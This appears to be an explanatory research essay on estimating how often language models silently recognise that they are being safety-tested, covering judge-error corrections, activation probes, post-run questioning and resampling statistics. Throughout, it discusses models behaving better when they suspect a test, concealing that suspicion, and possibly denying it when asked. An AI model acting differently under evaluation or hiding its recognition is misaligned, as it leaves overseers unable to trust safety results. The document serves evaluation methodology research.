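# Estimating how much test recognition language models leave unsaid

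## What is counted, what is missed and how the two relate

Evaluation awareness, or test recognition, is a language model's belief, during a task, that it is being tested and not in real use. It matters because developers rely partly on safety evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. A safety evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could do something harmful, such as helping with a dangerous request, lying to a user or sabotaging research, and measures how often it does. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the measured rate of misbehaviour would then be too low.

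In an early public case described by Fortune (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked during safety tests that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also examined the model, could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the model's low deception rates. Developers now often publish how frequently a model makes such remarks, which is fairly easy to count. But a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and how often this happens is much harder to estimate.

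### Reading a model's words and its activations

Most recent models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Remarks such as "this looks like a test" mostly appear there. A run is a model's complete attempt at one prompt or task, including both the reasoning and the answer. Since an evaluation can produce thousands of runs, researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to read each run and flag statements of test recognition.

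The measured rate of test recognition depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had a judge grade the outputs of six openly available models from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test), and told it to pick the lower grade when in doubt. For one model, Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of outputs got a grade above 0, but nearly all of those were classed as "weak or ambiguous". Only 0.13% of outputs reached the grades for explicit awareness or strategic adaptation. Either figure could be reported as the rate at which the model says it is being tested, though they differ by a factor of almost fifty.

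Other methods examine a model's activations instead of its words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from these numbers. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's probe score is how far its activations lie along that direction. In steering, researchers add such a direction to the activations during a run to strengthen or weaken the property, and see how the output changes.

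A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property so they can check whether their methods find it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species that laboratories study because they can control it.

### The quantities

Verbalized evaluation awareness is recognition of a test that the model puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines the unverbalized kind as "an internal model state reflecting the recognition of an evaluative task" that does not cause the model to produce words acknowledging the test. The definition doesn't require any change in behaviour.

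Donnelly and colleagues also allow recognition to begin partway through a run. At each step of the text, they treat awareness as either active or not, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. A run counts as a recognising run if awareness becomes active at any step. This is a simplification, since a model may be half sure, but it makes counting possible.

Take a set of runs on one evaluation. The recognition rate, *a*, is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, whether or not it says so. The verbalized rate, *v*, is the share in which it recognises the test and says so in its reasoning or answer. The undercount is the difference between them:

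*u* = *a* − *v*

The verbalization share is the fraction of recognising runs in which the model says so:

*s* = *v* / *a*

Rearranging the last line gives *v* = *a* × *s*. The published number is therefore the product of two unknowns: how often the model recognises tests and how readily it mentions them. If the number changes, we can't tell from it which of the two changed. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be.

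| Invented case | *a* | *s* | *v* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10 points |
| Successor that recognises more and says less | 50% | 10% | 5% | 45 points |
| Successor that simply recognises less | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 points |

Out of 1,000 runs, the earlier model recognises the test in 200 and verbalizes this in 100. The successor in the middle row recognises it in 500 and verbalizes this in 50. Its recognition rate is two and a half times as high and its undercount has more than quadrupled, even though its verbalized rate has halved. The successor in the bottom row also has a verbalized rate of 5% but has improved on the earlier model, so the two successors can't be distinguished by their verbalized rates alone.

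The middle row is plausible. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards, but mentioned them far less often unprompted.

Rates also depend on whether they count turns or whole runs. TechRadar quoted an Anthropic researcher as saying that the company's model Claude Mythos showed signs of being internally aware of evaluation on 7.6% of turns, and that in most of these cases it did not say so. If the internal readings are right, *s* was below one half on those turns. But a run contains many turns. Suppose every run had 20. If the aware turns filled whole runs, 7.6% of runs would contain recognition, and if they occurred independently of one another, about 79% would, so a rate per turn can't simply stand in for *a*.

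### Three meanings of recognition

The definitions above depend on the word "recognises", which researchers use for at least three different things: a model's activations distinguish test-like input from other input, the model believes that it is being tested, or that belief changes what the model does. These can occur in different numbers of runs, so each has its own undercount.

There is fairly good evidence that models' activations differ between tests and real use. Heidari and colleagues applied their probe to real user conversations and to items from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random MASK item as more test-like than a random conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. The judge, meanwhile, gave grade 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on MASK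 prompts.

The gap between those two results does not show that models silently believe they are being tested. Benchmark items differ from user conversations in topic, tone and layout, so a direction in the activations that tracks exam-like wording would separate them too. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions do not separate them, but this only rules out the possibility that any direction would. They also found the separation in the base versions of the Olmo models, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained as assistants. It is hard to see what it would mean for such a model to believe that someone is testing it. The distinction could well be present in almost every evaluation run. If so, an undercount based on it would include nearly every run the judge leaves unflagged, which is not very alarming in itself.

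The probe scores are also poor predictors of which outputs will contain a remark. The rank correlation between probe score and judge grade stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models the peak correlation was lower than a random direction's. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because when only one output in twenty has a grade above 0, even a probe that ranked all of those outputs at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. Still, a peak correlation no higher than a random direction's does not support treating the probe score as a measure of belief.

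Here *a* stands for belief, meaning that the model has the conclusion "this is a test" in some usable form and could draw on it when it answers or acts. This implies nothing about consciousness. The belief can also take more than one form. Donnelly and colleagues had a judge separate remarks that a prompt is a test question from remarks that someone is evaluating the model's conduct, and the two hardly overlap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, Qwen3.5-27B made the "test question" kind of remark in 34.5% of cases and the "evaluating me" kind in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14%. For a safety evaluation, the second kind is presumably the one to worry about, and a judge that pools both will include harmless observations about format in *v*.

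Researchers also can't be certain whether a model believed it was being tested just from knowing whether the prompt came from an evaluation. The same model made "evaluating me" remarks on 9.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot for their own purposes, and in other cases the model may have been wrong. Conversely, a model can treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request.

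Test recognition ultimately matters for a safety evaluation through its effect on behaviour, but a model can conclude that it is in a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. In one, adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, while in another a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers. The recognition effect, *e*, measures this change in behaviour. Among runs in which the model recognises the test, *e* is the misbehaviour rate there would have been without recognition minus the actual rate. A positive *e* means that recognition made the model look safer. It can also be zero, or negative if a model misbehaves more once it decides that nothing is real. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without recognition, so the effect can't be seen in a single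 run, only as a difference between rates.

The undercount can vary widely depending on what is being counted, as another invented example shows. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the activations mark the input as test-like in 900, the model believes it is being tested in 500, and this belief changes its behaviour in 120. The model states the belief in 50 runs, including 20 of the 120 in which it changes behaviour. The undercount is then 850 runs for the distinction in the activations, 450 for belief and 100 for changed behaviour. Treating all 50 statements as evidence of changed behaviour would wrongly include the 30 runs in which the belief made no difference to what the model did. So *v* can be a floor for belief without being a floor for effect, and anyone who quotes an undercount needs to say which of the three it refers to.

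### What the verbalized rate allows on its own

Suppose the judge's flags are all correct, so that every flagged run really is a recognising run. Then *a* is at least *v*. The rest of the runs are silent, and some unknown fraction *q* of them contain recognition:

*a* = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *q*

Without further information, *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, so *a* can be anything from *v* to 100%. If the verbalized rate is 5%, *a* can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and every value in that range fits the same transcripts equally well. The undercount is therefore between 0 and 95 percentage points.

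This range is widest when the verbalized rate is lowest. If a model says in 80% of runs that it is being tested, the recognition rate lies between 80% and 100%, which is fairly precise. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the judge gave a grade above 0 to only 0.17% of outputs from Nemotron3-49B. Taken alone, that figure is compatible with almost any recognition rate.

For the same reason, keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested doesn't help much. Anthropic drew the main case studies from such transcripts in one audit described on its Alignment Science Blog, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to settle the question.

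Anthropic has also made a broader admission. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe, and that existing ways of quantifying this awareness are imperfect. This admission concerns *a* as well as *v*, because it allows that all the current measures together may fall short, but it doesn't include an estimate of the shortfall.

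Sources disagree about what the admission implies for safety claims. The same Risk Report argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines Anthropic's alignment assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this and holds that awareness could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The last point seems right, because a model with something to hide has the most to gain from noticing a test and not saying so. Both *u* and *e* could therefore be largest in the models that the tests are meant to catch. An average undercount from well-behaved models would then be a poor guide to the undercount in dangerously misaligned ones.

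Narrowing the range of possible recognition rates requires information beyond the verbalized rate, such as a lower bound on the verbalization share *s*. If there were reason to think that a model mentions at least a quarter of the tests it recognises, a verbalized rate of 5% would mean a recognition rate of at most 20%. If it mentions at least a tenth, the recognition rate would be at most 50%. But such a bound needs its own evidence, and it may no longer hold after the next round of training, as the middle row of the table above illustrates.

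The other route is to estimate *q* by examining the silent runs. Researchers can question the model after the run or read its activations. They can also steer the model, or make the test more realistic, and see whether its behaviour shifts. If the model behaves less well in silent runs when the test looks more like real use, and the change only weakened recognition, then the model must have recognised the test in some of the original runs, which raises the bottom of the range.

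Lowering the top of the range is harder, because it takes evidence that recognition was absent. A detector that flags nothing provides this evidence only if it would have flagged recognition had it been there, so researchers need to know its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags. To measure that, they need runs in which they already know whether the model recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues point out that ordinary runs don't come with this label. Asking the model changes the input, and its answer in a separate interaction doesn't show what it recognised in the original one. They therefore trained a model organism to print a marker whenever it takes a prompt for a test.

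## When the verbalized rate is a valid lower bound

Developers estimate the verbalized rate, *v*, from the share of runs that a judge flags, which can be higher or lower than *v*. This share is a reliable lower bound on the recognition rate only if few of the flags are wrong.

### From runs to a percentage

Donnelly and colleagues took 200 of Qwen3.5-27B's runs from almost every one of their 16 prompt sets and passed the reasoning to a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. The judge did not see the prompt, the answer or the name of the prompt set. It gave one yes-or-no label for evaluation intent (remarks like "evaluating me") and another for test questions. For each "yes", it had to quote the supporting sentences word for word. The rate is the number of "yes" labels divided by the number of passages with a usable reply.

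If the judge misses genuine remarks, the count falls, so the verbalized rate is still a valid lower bound. But if it flags passages that contain no such remark, the count rises and may exceed the true rate. The judge's sensitivity therefore affects how useful the bound is, while the bound's validity depends on specificity, the share of runs without a remark that the judge correctly leaves unflagged.

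### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate and gave an adjustment. It carries over directly to judges. Let *f* be the share of runs that the judge flags. Some flags come from runs with a genuine remark and the others from runs without one:

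*f* = *v* × sensitivity + (1 − *v*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *v* gives the correction:

*v* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of runs, with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 90%. Then *v* is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 runs, about 114 contain a genuine remark, and the judge catches 102 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,886, or 198 runs, so two thirds of the 300 flags are false. Reporting that the model recognises the test in "at least 3%" of runs would therefore put the lower bound about 2.6 times too high.

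At such low rates, sensitivity hardly matters. Lowering it to 70% moves the estimate from 1.1% to 1.5%. Changing specificity by one percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, as the table shows for the same flagged share of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%.

| Specificity | Corrected *v* | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 100% |
| 98% | 1.1% | 66% |
| 99% | 2.2% | 33% |
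| 99.5% | 2.8% | 16% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 0% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the bias changes direction. The raw count is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). This threshold is about 17% for the judge in this example. The flagged share for evaluation intent was below this threshold in 14 of the 16 prompt sets that Donnelly and colleagues used.

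The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, which have to be estimated from runs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose people label 50 runs with a remark and 200 without, the judge classifies 45 of the first group and 196 of the second correctly, and the evaluation has 1,000 runs. Without the small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 1.1% runs from zero to about 3.6%, so it is possible that every flag was false. With 2,000 labelled runs without a remark and 10,000 evaluation runs, the interval narrows to roughly 0.3% to 1.9%. When remarks are rare, almost all of the labelling should go into runs without one.

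Donnelly and colleagues checked their judge against a human reader, but their check does not fit the correction formula. One author read 50 reasoning passages, 35 of which the judge had flagged for at least one kind of remark, and confirmed all 26 test-question flags but only 14 of the 18 intent flags. The judge had therefore wrongly flagged 4 of the 36 passages with no intent remark, an apparent specificity of 89%. With that specificity and a flagged share of 9.5%, the correction gives an impossible negative rate. The specificity looks this low because flagged passages are much more common in this set than in ordinary runs.

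In the check, 78% of the intent flags were correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 91%. Across all 16 prompt sets, the judge flagged 8.8% of passages for intent. If about 22% of those flags are wrong, false positives make up about 2% of passages, which implies a specificity of about 98%. So the worked example isn't especially pessimistic, at least if the four errors in the check are typical.

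### When the judge flags nothing

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate has sampling error. If the judge flags none of *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This is because a rate of *p* produces no flags in *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. The judge found no intent remarks in Qwen3.5-27B's 200 runs on the exam benchmark MMLU, so the true rate there could be as high as about 1.5%.

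This limit assumes that the outputs are independent. Heidari and colleagues sampled three outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. None of Gemma4-31B's 3,000 outputs got the top grade on their scale, which would put the limit at 0.1%. But if a model tends to respond to the same prompt in the same way each time, the effective sample is closer to 1,000 and the limit closer to 0.3%. Either way, the limit applies only to remarks, not to silent recognition.

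If any runs are flagged, the bottom of the confidence interval for the flag rate is a more defensible lower bound than the observed rate. For 19 flags in 200 runs, the interval is about 6% to 14%, so the lower bound is about 6%, before any correction for the judge's errors.

### What the rubrics count

The correction assumes that a run either contains a remark or doesn't, but whether it does depends on the rubric, the written instructions that define what the judge should flag. Heidari and colleagues' 0–3 scale and Donnelly and colleagues' two labels divide the same material quite differently.

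| | Heidari and colleagues | Donnelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text the judge reads | The question, plus the answer or the reasoning | The reasoning only |
| Output | One grade, 0 to 3 | Two separate yes/no labels |
| A passing thought that the user might be testing the model | Grade 1 or 2, depending on clarity | Yes for intent |
| A suspicion that the model goes on to reject | No specific rule | No |
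| A remark that the question looks like a benchmark item | Same scale as remarks about intent | Yes for test question, no for intent |
| Changing the answer because of the test | Grade 3 | No separate label |
| Check against human readers | None | 50 passages |

The 0–3 scale measures how clear the remark is and, at the top, whether it guides what the model does, but it doesn't separate remarks about format from remarks about intent. Donnelly and colleagues label those two separately, but they give a passing thought and a plan built around the test the same label. Both distinctions would be useful in a safety evaluation, since a suspicion about intent that shapes the answer is the case most likely to distort the result.

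Neither rubric requires the model to firmly believe it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues told their judge to count a tentative suspicion unless the model takes it back, and grade 2 on the other scale covers a model that recognises it "may be" in an evaluation. The published rate is therefore closer to a rate of voiced suspicion than of voiced belief. Any estimate of silent recognition has to use the same threshold, or the undercount will be based on comparing certainty in some runs with suspicion in others.

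Heidari and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because their judge leaned towards the lower grade. That helps with close calls but doesn't prevent confident mistakes. In one grade 1 output, Qwen3-32B was playing a spokesman for an American football team and wrote that a reporter was probably "testing my confidence". This thought is about a character in the scenario and doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues also reread 60 outputs that had received grade 1 from this judge and a high score from a looser one, and about a third contained no speculation about being tested. Most of the nonzero grades in the study were grade 1, so it is risky to treat the rate of nonzero grades as a lower bound on recognition.

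### Do judges agree with each other?

The looser judge was part of a robustness check in which Heidari and colleagues had the same judge model, GPT-5.4, score 30,000 outputs again, this time from 0 to 100 for "awareness of being tested/observed". The new instructions defined only the two ends of the scale and had no rule for doubtful cases.

This judge scored 57% to 67% of outputs above zero on the versions of Olmo3 beyond the base stage, whereas the 0–3 judge had flagged 3% to 6%. To find out why, Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs from Qwen3 and Olmo3 models that scored at least 75 on the loose scale but 0 on the strict one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others reasoned about the task or an assigned role, such as how a supermarket manager should explain a closure to a customer. A developer who used only the loose rubric could have reported a "lower bound" of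 about 60% that consisted almost entirely of false positives.

On the Qwen3 models, the two judges flagged largely different outputs. For Qwen3-8B, they agreed on whether the score was above zero for 92.3% of outputs. But one judge flagged 5.4% of outputs and the other 3.1%, and two judges flagging at random at those rates would agree 91.8% of the time, because both would nearly always say "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.06 for Qwen3-8B and did not exceed 0.09 for any model or training stage.

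Judges of other safety properties show the same pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases where raw agreement was high but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative, and concludes that such judges suit clear, surface-level signals better than nuanced ones. They should therefore be better at detecting a named benchmark than a hint that a request seems staged.

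High agreement between judges wouldn't show that their labels are correct either. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) examined three judges that scored the quality of written outputs and found that sharing the structure of a rubric was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement. Scoring quality is a different task from spotting remarks about tests, but the problem probably carries over, because judges with the same instructions can make the same mistakes. Comparison with careful human labels is better evidence, and Donnelly and colleagues made a small start with 50 passages and a single annotator.

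A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. The loose rubric flagged 3.2% of outputs from Qwen3-32B and 59.8% from the reasoning version of Olmo3-32B, whereas the strict one flagged 5.3% and 6.1%. Most of the gap under the loose rubric came from the way Olmo3 writes about its instructions. Correcting both models' figures with the same pair of error rates would not remove this spurious difference.

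In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this problem for judges that grade exam answers. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction remains valid when the mix of cases changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another, where 0 means no better than chance. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error in the inputs. In one comparison, sharing error rates across models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

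A developer who compares a new model's verbalized rate with its predecessor's needs labelled runs from both. Without them, a lower rate could mean that the new model mentions tests less, or only that its new reasoning style draws fewer false flags.

### Remarks about tests in real conversations

WildChat provides one of the few measures of how often a judge flags runs that did not come from an evaluation. The judge flagged 9.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's 200 WildChat runs for evaluation intent and 7.5% for test-question awareness. The evaluation-intent rate was higher than on 9 of the 15 evaluation sets, including StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, where it was 7.5%.

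Judge error could explain part of this. None of the 50 passages in the human check came from WildChat, and the judge could not see what the user had asked for. If a user wants help writing a quiz, reasoning about tests may look like reasoning about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues ran into a similar ambiguity on a benchmark where the task was to assess another AI's answer, and added examples to the judge's instructions for it. But error is unlikely to explain all of the result for intent. With a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is still 8.5%, and for all 19 flags to be false, the judge would have to be wrong about nearly one run in ten.

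Some evidence supports the idea that users were testing the chatbot. WildChat's users are anonymous, and Donnelly and colleagues note that the collection may lean towards toxic content and that many of its jailbreak-style prompts, which try to get round a model's safety rules, resemble evaluation data. A model that suspects such a user of probing its limits may well be right. Remarks about test questions could often be right too, because people paste in homework and exam questions. The third possibility is that the model mistook an ordinary request for a test. Reading the flagged passages (at most 34) alongside the users' prompts would help considerably to distinguish these three explanations.

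False flags make the bound invalid, but false beliefs do not, because *a* counts beliefs whether or not they are correct. False beliefs do change what a given rate implies. If a model is suspicious in 9.5% of real conversations and 14% of runs on the harmful requests in HarmBench, much of its suspicion during the evaluation may be a habit it also has in ordinary use. Any good behaviour the habit produces would then appear in both places, so the evaluation would overstate the model's safety by less than the 14% suggests.

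### Remarks the judge never sees

A judge can only flag text that it receives. Donnelly and colleagues gave their judge only the reasoning, so it missed any remark about being tested that appeared only in the answer. Heidari and colleagues graded answers and reasoning separately and state that their main figures concern the answers, although some of their printed examples open with the model's reasoning. They also capped each output at 1,024 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, which was not among their models, typically wrote about 3,700 tokens in response to a WildChat prompt, so the same cap would remove most of the text in which a remark could occur.

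Some developers keep a model's raw reasoning private and give outsiders only a summary written by another model, or nothing. This lowers the sensitivity in the formula. If the summary preserves a third of the remarks and the judge catches 90% of those, the overall sensitivity is 30%. For a model with a verbalized rate of 10%, outside evaluators would find remarks in 3% of runs, while the developer, using the same judge on the full reasoning, would find them in 9%. Both figures are valid lower bounds if there are no false flags, and they differ only because the developer has access to the full reasoning.

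Summaries can also introduce false flags. If "a tricky question" in the raw reasoning becomes "a test question" in the summary, the judge will count a remark that isn't in the raw reasoning. Before anyone treats a rate from summaries as a lower bound, someone with access to the raw reasoning needs to compare it with the summaries on a sample of runs.

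## Asking afterwards, resampling and reading token probabilities

A single run contains only the remarks the model happened to make. Researchers can learn more by asking the model afterwards whether the run was a test, running the same prompt many times, or reading the probability the model gave to a remark it didn't write.

### Questioning the model after the run

The usual way of asking comes from Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, frontier models asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use do so well above chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute reuses the paper's questions, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers load a finished run back into the model's context and add a user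 message asking whether the interaction so far was an evaluation. The model explains briefly, then answers. In a second version, the pairwise comparison, the model sees two transcripts in random order and must pick the one more likely to be a test.

The Institute applied both versions to Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days. Anthropic published the Institute's findings in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The last two columns below follow from the first two if the model's answer shows what it believed during the run.

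| Model | Mentions a test unprompted | Calls a single run a test when asked | Implied *s* | Implied *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 76% | 3.6 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 88% | 1.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 5% | 43.2 points |

At face value, the results suggest that Opus 4.5 mentioned nearly every test it recognised, while Opus 4.6 mentioned about one in twenty. Anthropic interprets them to mean that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "is not consistently forthright about this awareness".

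That reading may be right, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The Institute doesn't say that the two rates come from the same runs. Souly and colleagues' earlier study, which included a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, used two kinds of simulation. Some runs gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, and others were ordinary coding tasks modelled on the Institute's own use of Claude Code. When asked afterwards, models often called the sabotage runs tests, but they called the ordinary simulations tests only about as often as they did real sessions. An answer rate of 12.5% would be surprisingly low for the sabotage runs. If it comes from the ordinary tasks and the 11.0% comes from the sabotage runs, dividing one by the other doesn't give a verbalization share.

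Even if both measures come from the same runs, the runs that mention a test need not be the ones that answer "evaluation" when asked. Opus 4.5 could have mentioned a test in 11.0% of runs and answered "evaluation" in a largely different 12.5%. This is quite possible because the two measures have different thresholds. Souly and colleagues count any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and observe that models often go on to reason confidently as if the scenario were real. A model that raises the possibility and drops it would add to the unprompted rate and then answer "deployment" when asked. If either a mention or an answer of "evaluation" counts as recognition, the recognition rate for Opus 4.5 is between 12.5% and 23.5%, and *s* is between 47% and 88%. For Opus 4.6, *s* is about 5% either way, so this problem alone doesn't remove the contrast between the models.

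The unprompted rate also depends on how researchers count. In these tests another model plays the user and can roll the conversation back and try again, as it often does when the tested model becomes suspicious. If a model mentions a test in the first two attempts but not in the third, counting only the final attempt gives no mention, counting any attempt gives one, and averaging gives two thirds. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning in the earlier study, but in 11.4% in the later comparison. Apollo Research saw high levels of verbalized awareness in an early version of Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment. So a share of 5%, if it is right, applies only to the model in the Institute's scenarios.

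### Whether the question creates the answer

A larger problem is that the model may not have thought about tests until someone asked. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the objection that a question about testing is itself a sign of a test. The model can also see the whole run when it answers, including clues that appeared after it had made its important decisions. It may notice only on rereading that a tool's output was implausible.

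The correction for imperfect judges in the previous section can show how much this matters. Let *x* be the share of non-recognising runs in which the question produces a "yes" anyway, and suppose for now that the model never denies a belief it had. Then:

*a* = (0.455 − *x*) / (1 − *x*)

| Invented value of *x* | *a* for Opus 4.6 | *u* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5% | 43.2 points | 5% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 37.1 points | 6% |
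| 20% | 31.9% | 29.6 points | 7% |
| 30% | 22.1% | 19.8 points | 10% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 6.9 points | 25% |

The undercount disappears when *x* reaches about 44%. That is a lot of recognition for the question to create, and the same kind of question drew a "yes" from Opus 4.5 in only 12.5% of cases, so the wording alone can't be pushing every model towards "yes". But Opus 4.6 may be better at inspecting a transcript when told to look for signs of a test. It picked the right transcript in 80% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5, which fits this explanation. A more capable model would then have a higher *x* without being more suspicious during its runs.

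A useful check is to ask the model the same question after real sessions. If Opus 4.6 also called 40% of those tests, we would learn little about the simulations from the 45.5%. Souly and colleagues made this comparison for earlier models, but the statement in the system card doesn't give a rate for real sessions with Opus 4.6. Even the check doesn't give *x* exactly, because a "yes" after a real session could reflect a mistaken belief the model held during it.

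The wording of the question can have unpredictable effects. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a small project, included a prompt telling the model to guess between testing and deployment when building probes for Google's Gemma 3 models. This made the probe less accurate for the 1-billion-parameter model and substantially more accurate for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the instruction evidently changes what the model computes. Hoenig, a software engineer who reports related experiments, suggests asking the model to classify the conversation and counting only answers that mention evaluation unprompted, which he thinks may give a lower bound. This would remove the leading wording, but the model would still be examining the run afresh, so some of the recognition counted could be absent from the original run.

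Denial causes errors in the other direction. A model may suspect a test and later say it didn't, or give an explanation that doesn't match what drove its behaviour. If Opus 4.6 denied half of its beliefs that it was being tested, and the question created no new ones, a "yes" rate of 45.5% would mean a recognition rate of 91%. Anthropic's interpretation makes denial harder to dismiss, since a model that isn't forthright in its reasoning might not be forthright when questioned either.

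The rate of "yes" answers is therefore a lower bound on *a* if the question never prompts recognition that the model didn't already have, and an upper bound if the model never denies recognition that it did have. Without evidence for one of these conditions, the rate can't be treated as either bound. The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% is good evidence that Opus 4.6 can recognise more of these simulations than its predecessor could, but only moderate evidence that it recognised more of them while working without saying so.

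Pairwise accuracy is further still from a recognition rate. If a model knew the answer in some share of pairs and guessed in the rest, 80% accuracy would mean that it knew in 60% of them. During a run, however, it has no second transcript to compare with. The forum post *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* nevertheless argues that the pairwise figure matters. It cites the later Claude Opus 4.8, which verbalizes awareness about 21% of the time and picks out the test 79% of the time. The features that let the model choose correctly could also make it slightly suspicious during a run, and if misbehaving carries even a 1% risk of being caught, slight suspicion might be enough to deter it. The post offers this as an intuition, without an experiment. If it is correct, the recognition effect *e* leaves out part of the distortion, because it covers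 only runs in which the model concludes that it is in a test.

### Running the same prompt many times

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a remark about testing in one run and none in the next. Running the prompt 100 times shows how often the remark appears. Researchers sometimes report whether it appeared at least once instead, and readers can easily mistake that figure for a rate.

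If every run of a prompt has the same independent probability *p* of containing a remark, the chance of at least one remark in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that 97% of prompts produce at least one remark in 100 runs. If every prompt has the same chance *p* of producing a remark in a single run, then (1 − *p*)^100 is 0.03, and *p* is about 3.4%. A model that mentions testing in one run out of 29 could thus be reported as verbalizing awareness on 97% of prompts. That percentage also rises with the number of runs, even if the model is unchanged.

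| Chance of a remark in one run | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 100 runs | At least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% | over 99% |

Real prompts differ in *p*, which can only raise the average. The chance of at least one remark levels off as *p* increases, so prompts with a high *p* produce many remarks but add little to the 97%. In the extreme case, 97% of prompts could produce a remark in every run and the remaining 3% in none. The verbalized rate consistent with "97% at least once" therefore ranges from 3.4% to 97%. Anyone with the 100 runs can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the average.

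False flags build up in the same way. The judge in the previous section has an implied specificity of roughly 98%. At 98%, a judge would flag at least one of 100 runs for 87% of prompts, even if the model never made a genuine remark. At 99.9%, it would still do so for about 10% of prompts. An "at least once" measure therefore needs a far more specific judge than an average does, or a person to read every flagged run.

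How much silent recognition we can infer from repeated sampling depends on when recognition happens. Suppose the model forms its belief as soon as it reads the prompt, and only whether it mentions this is random. Then one genuine remark in 100 runs means that the model recognised the test in the other 99 too. In the example, *a* would be at least 97% and *s* at most 3.5%. Now suppose that the thought occurs to the model at random, in about 3.4% of runs, and that the model always writes it down. Then *a* is 3.4% and no recognition is silent, but the transcripts would look the same as in the first case.

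The average over many runs is still a verbalized rate, so it is a lower bound on the recognition rate when the flags are correct. More runs make it more precise but do not bring it closer to *a*. The share of prompts with at least one remark is a lower bound only if the prompt determines whether the model recognizes the test. Neither gives an upper bound. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams instead use resampling to remove such remarks from a model organism's reasoning.

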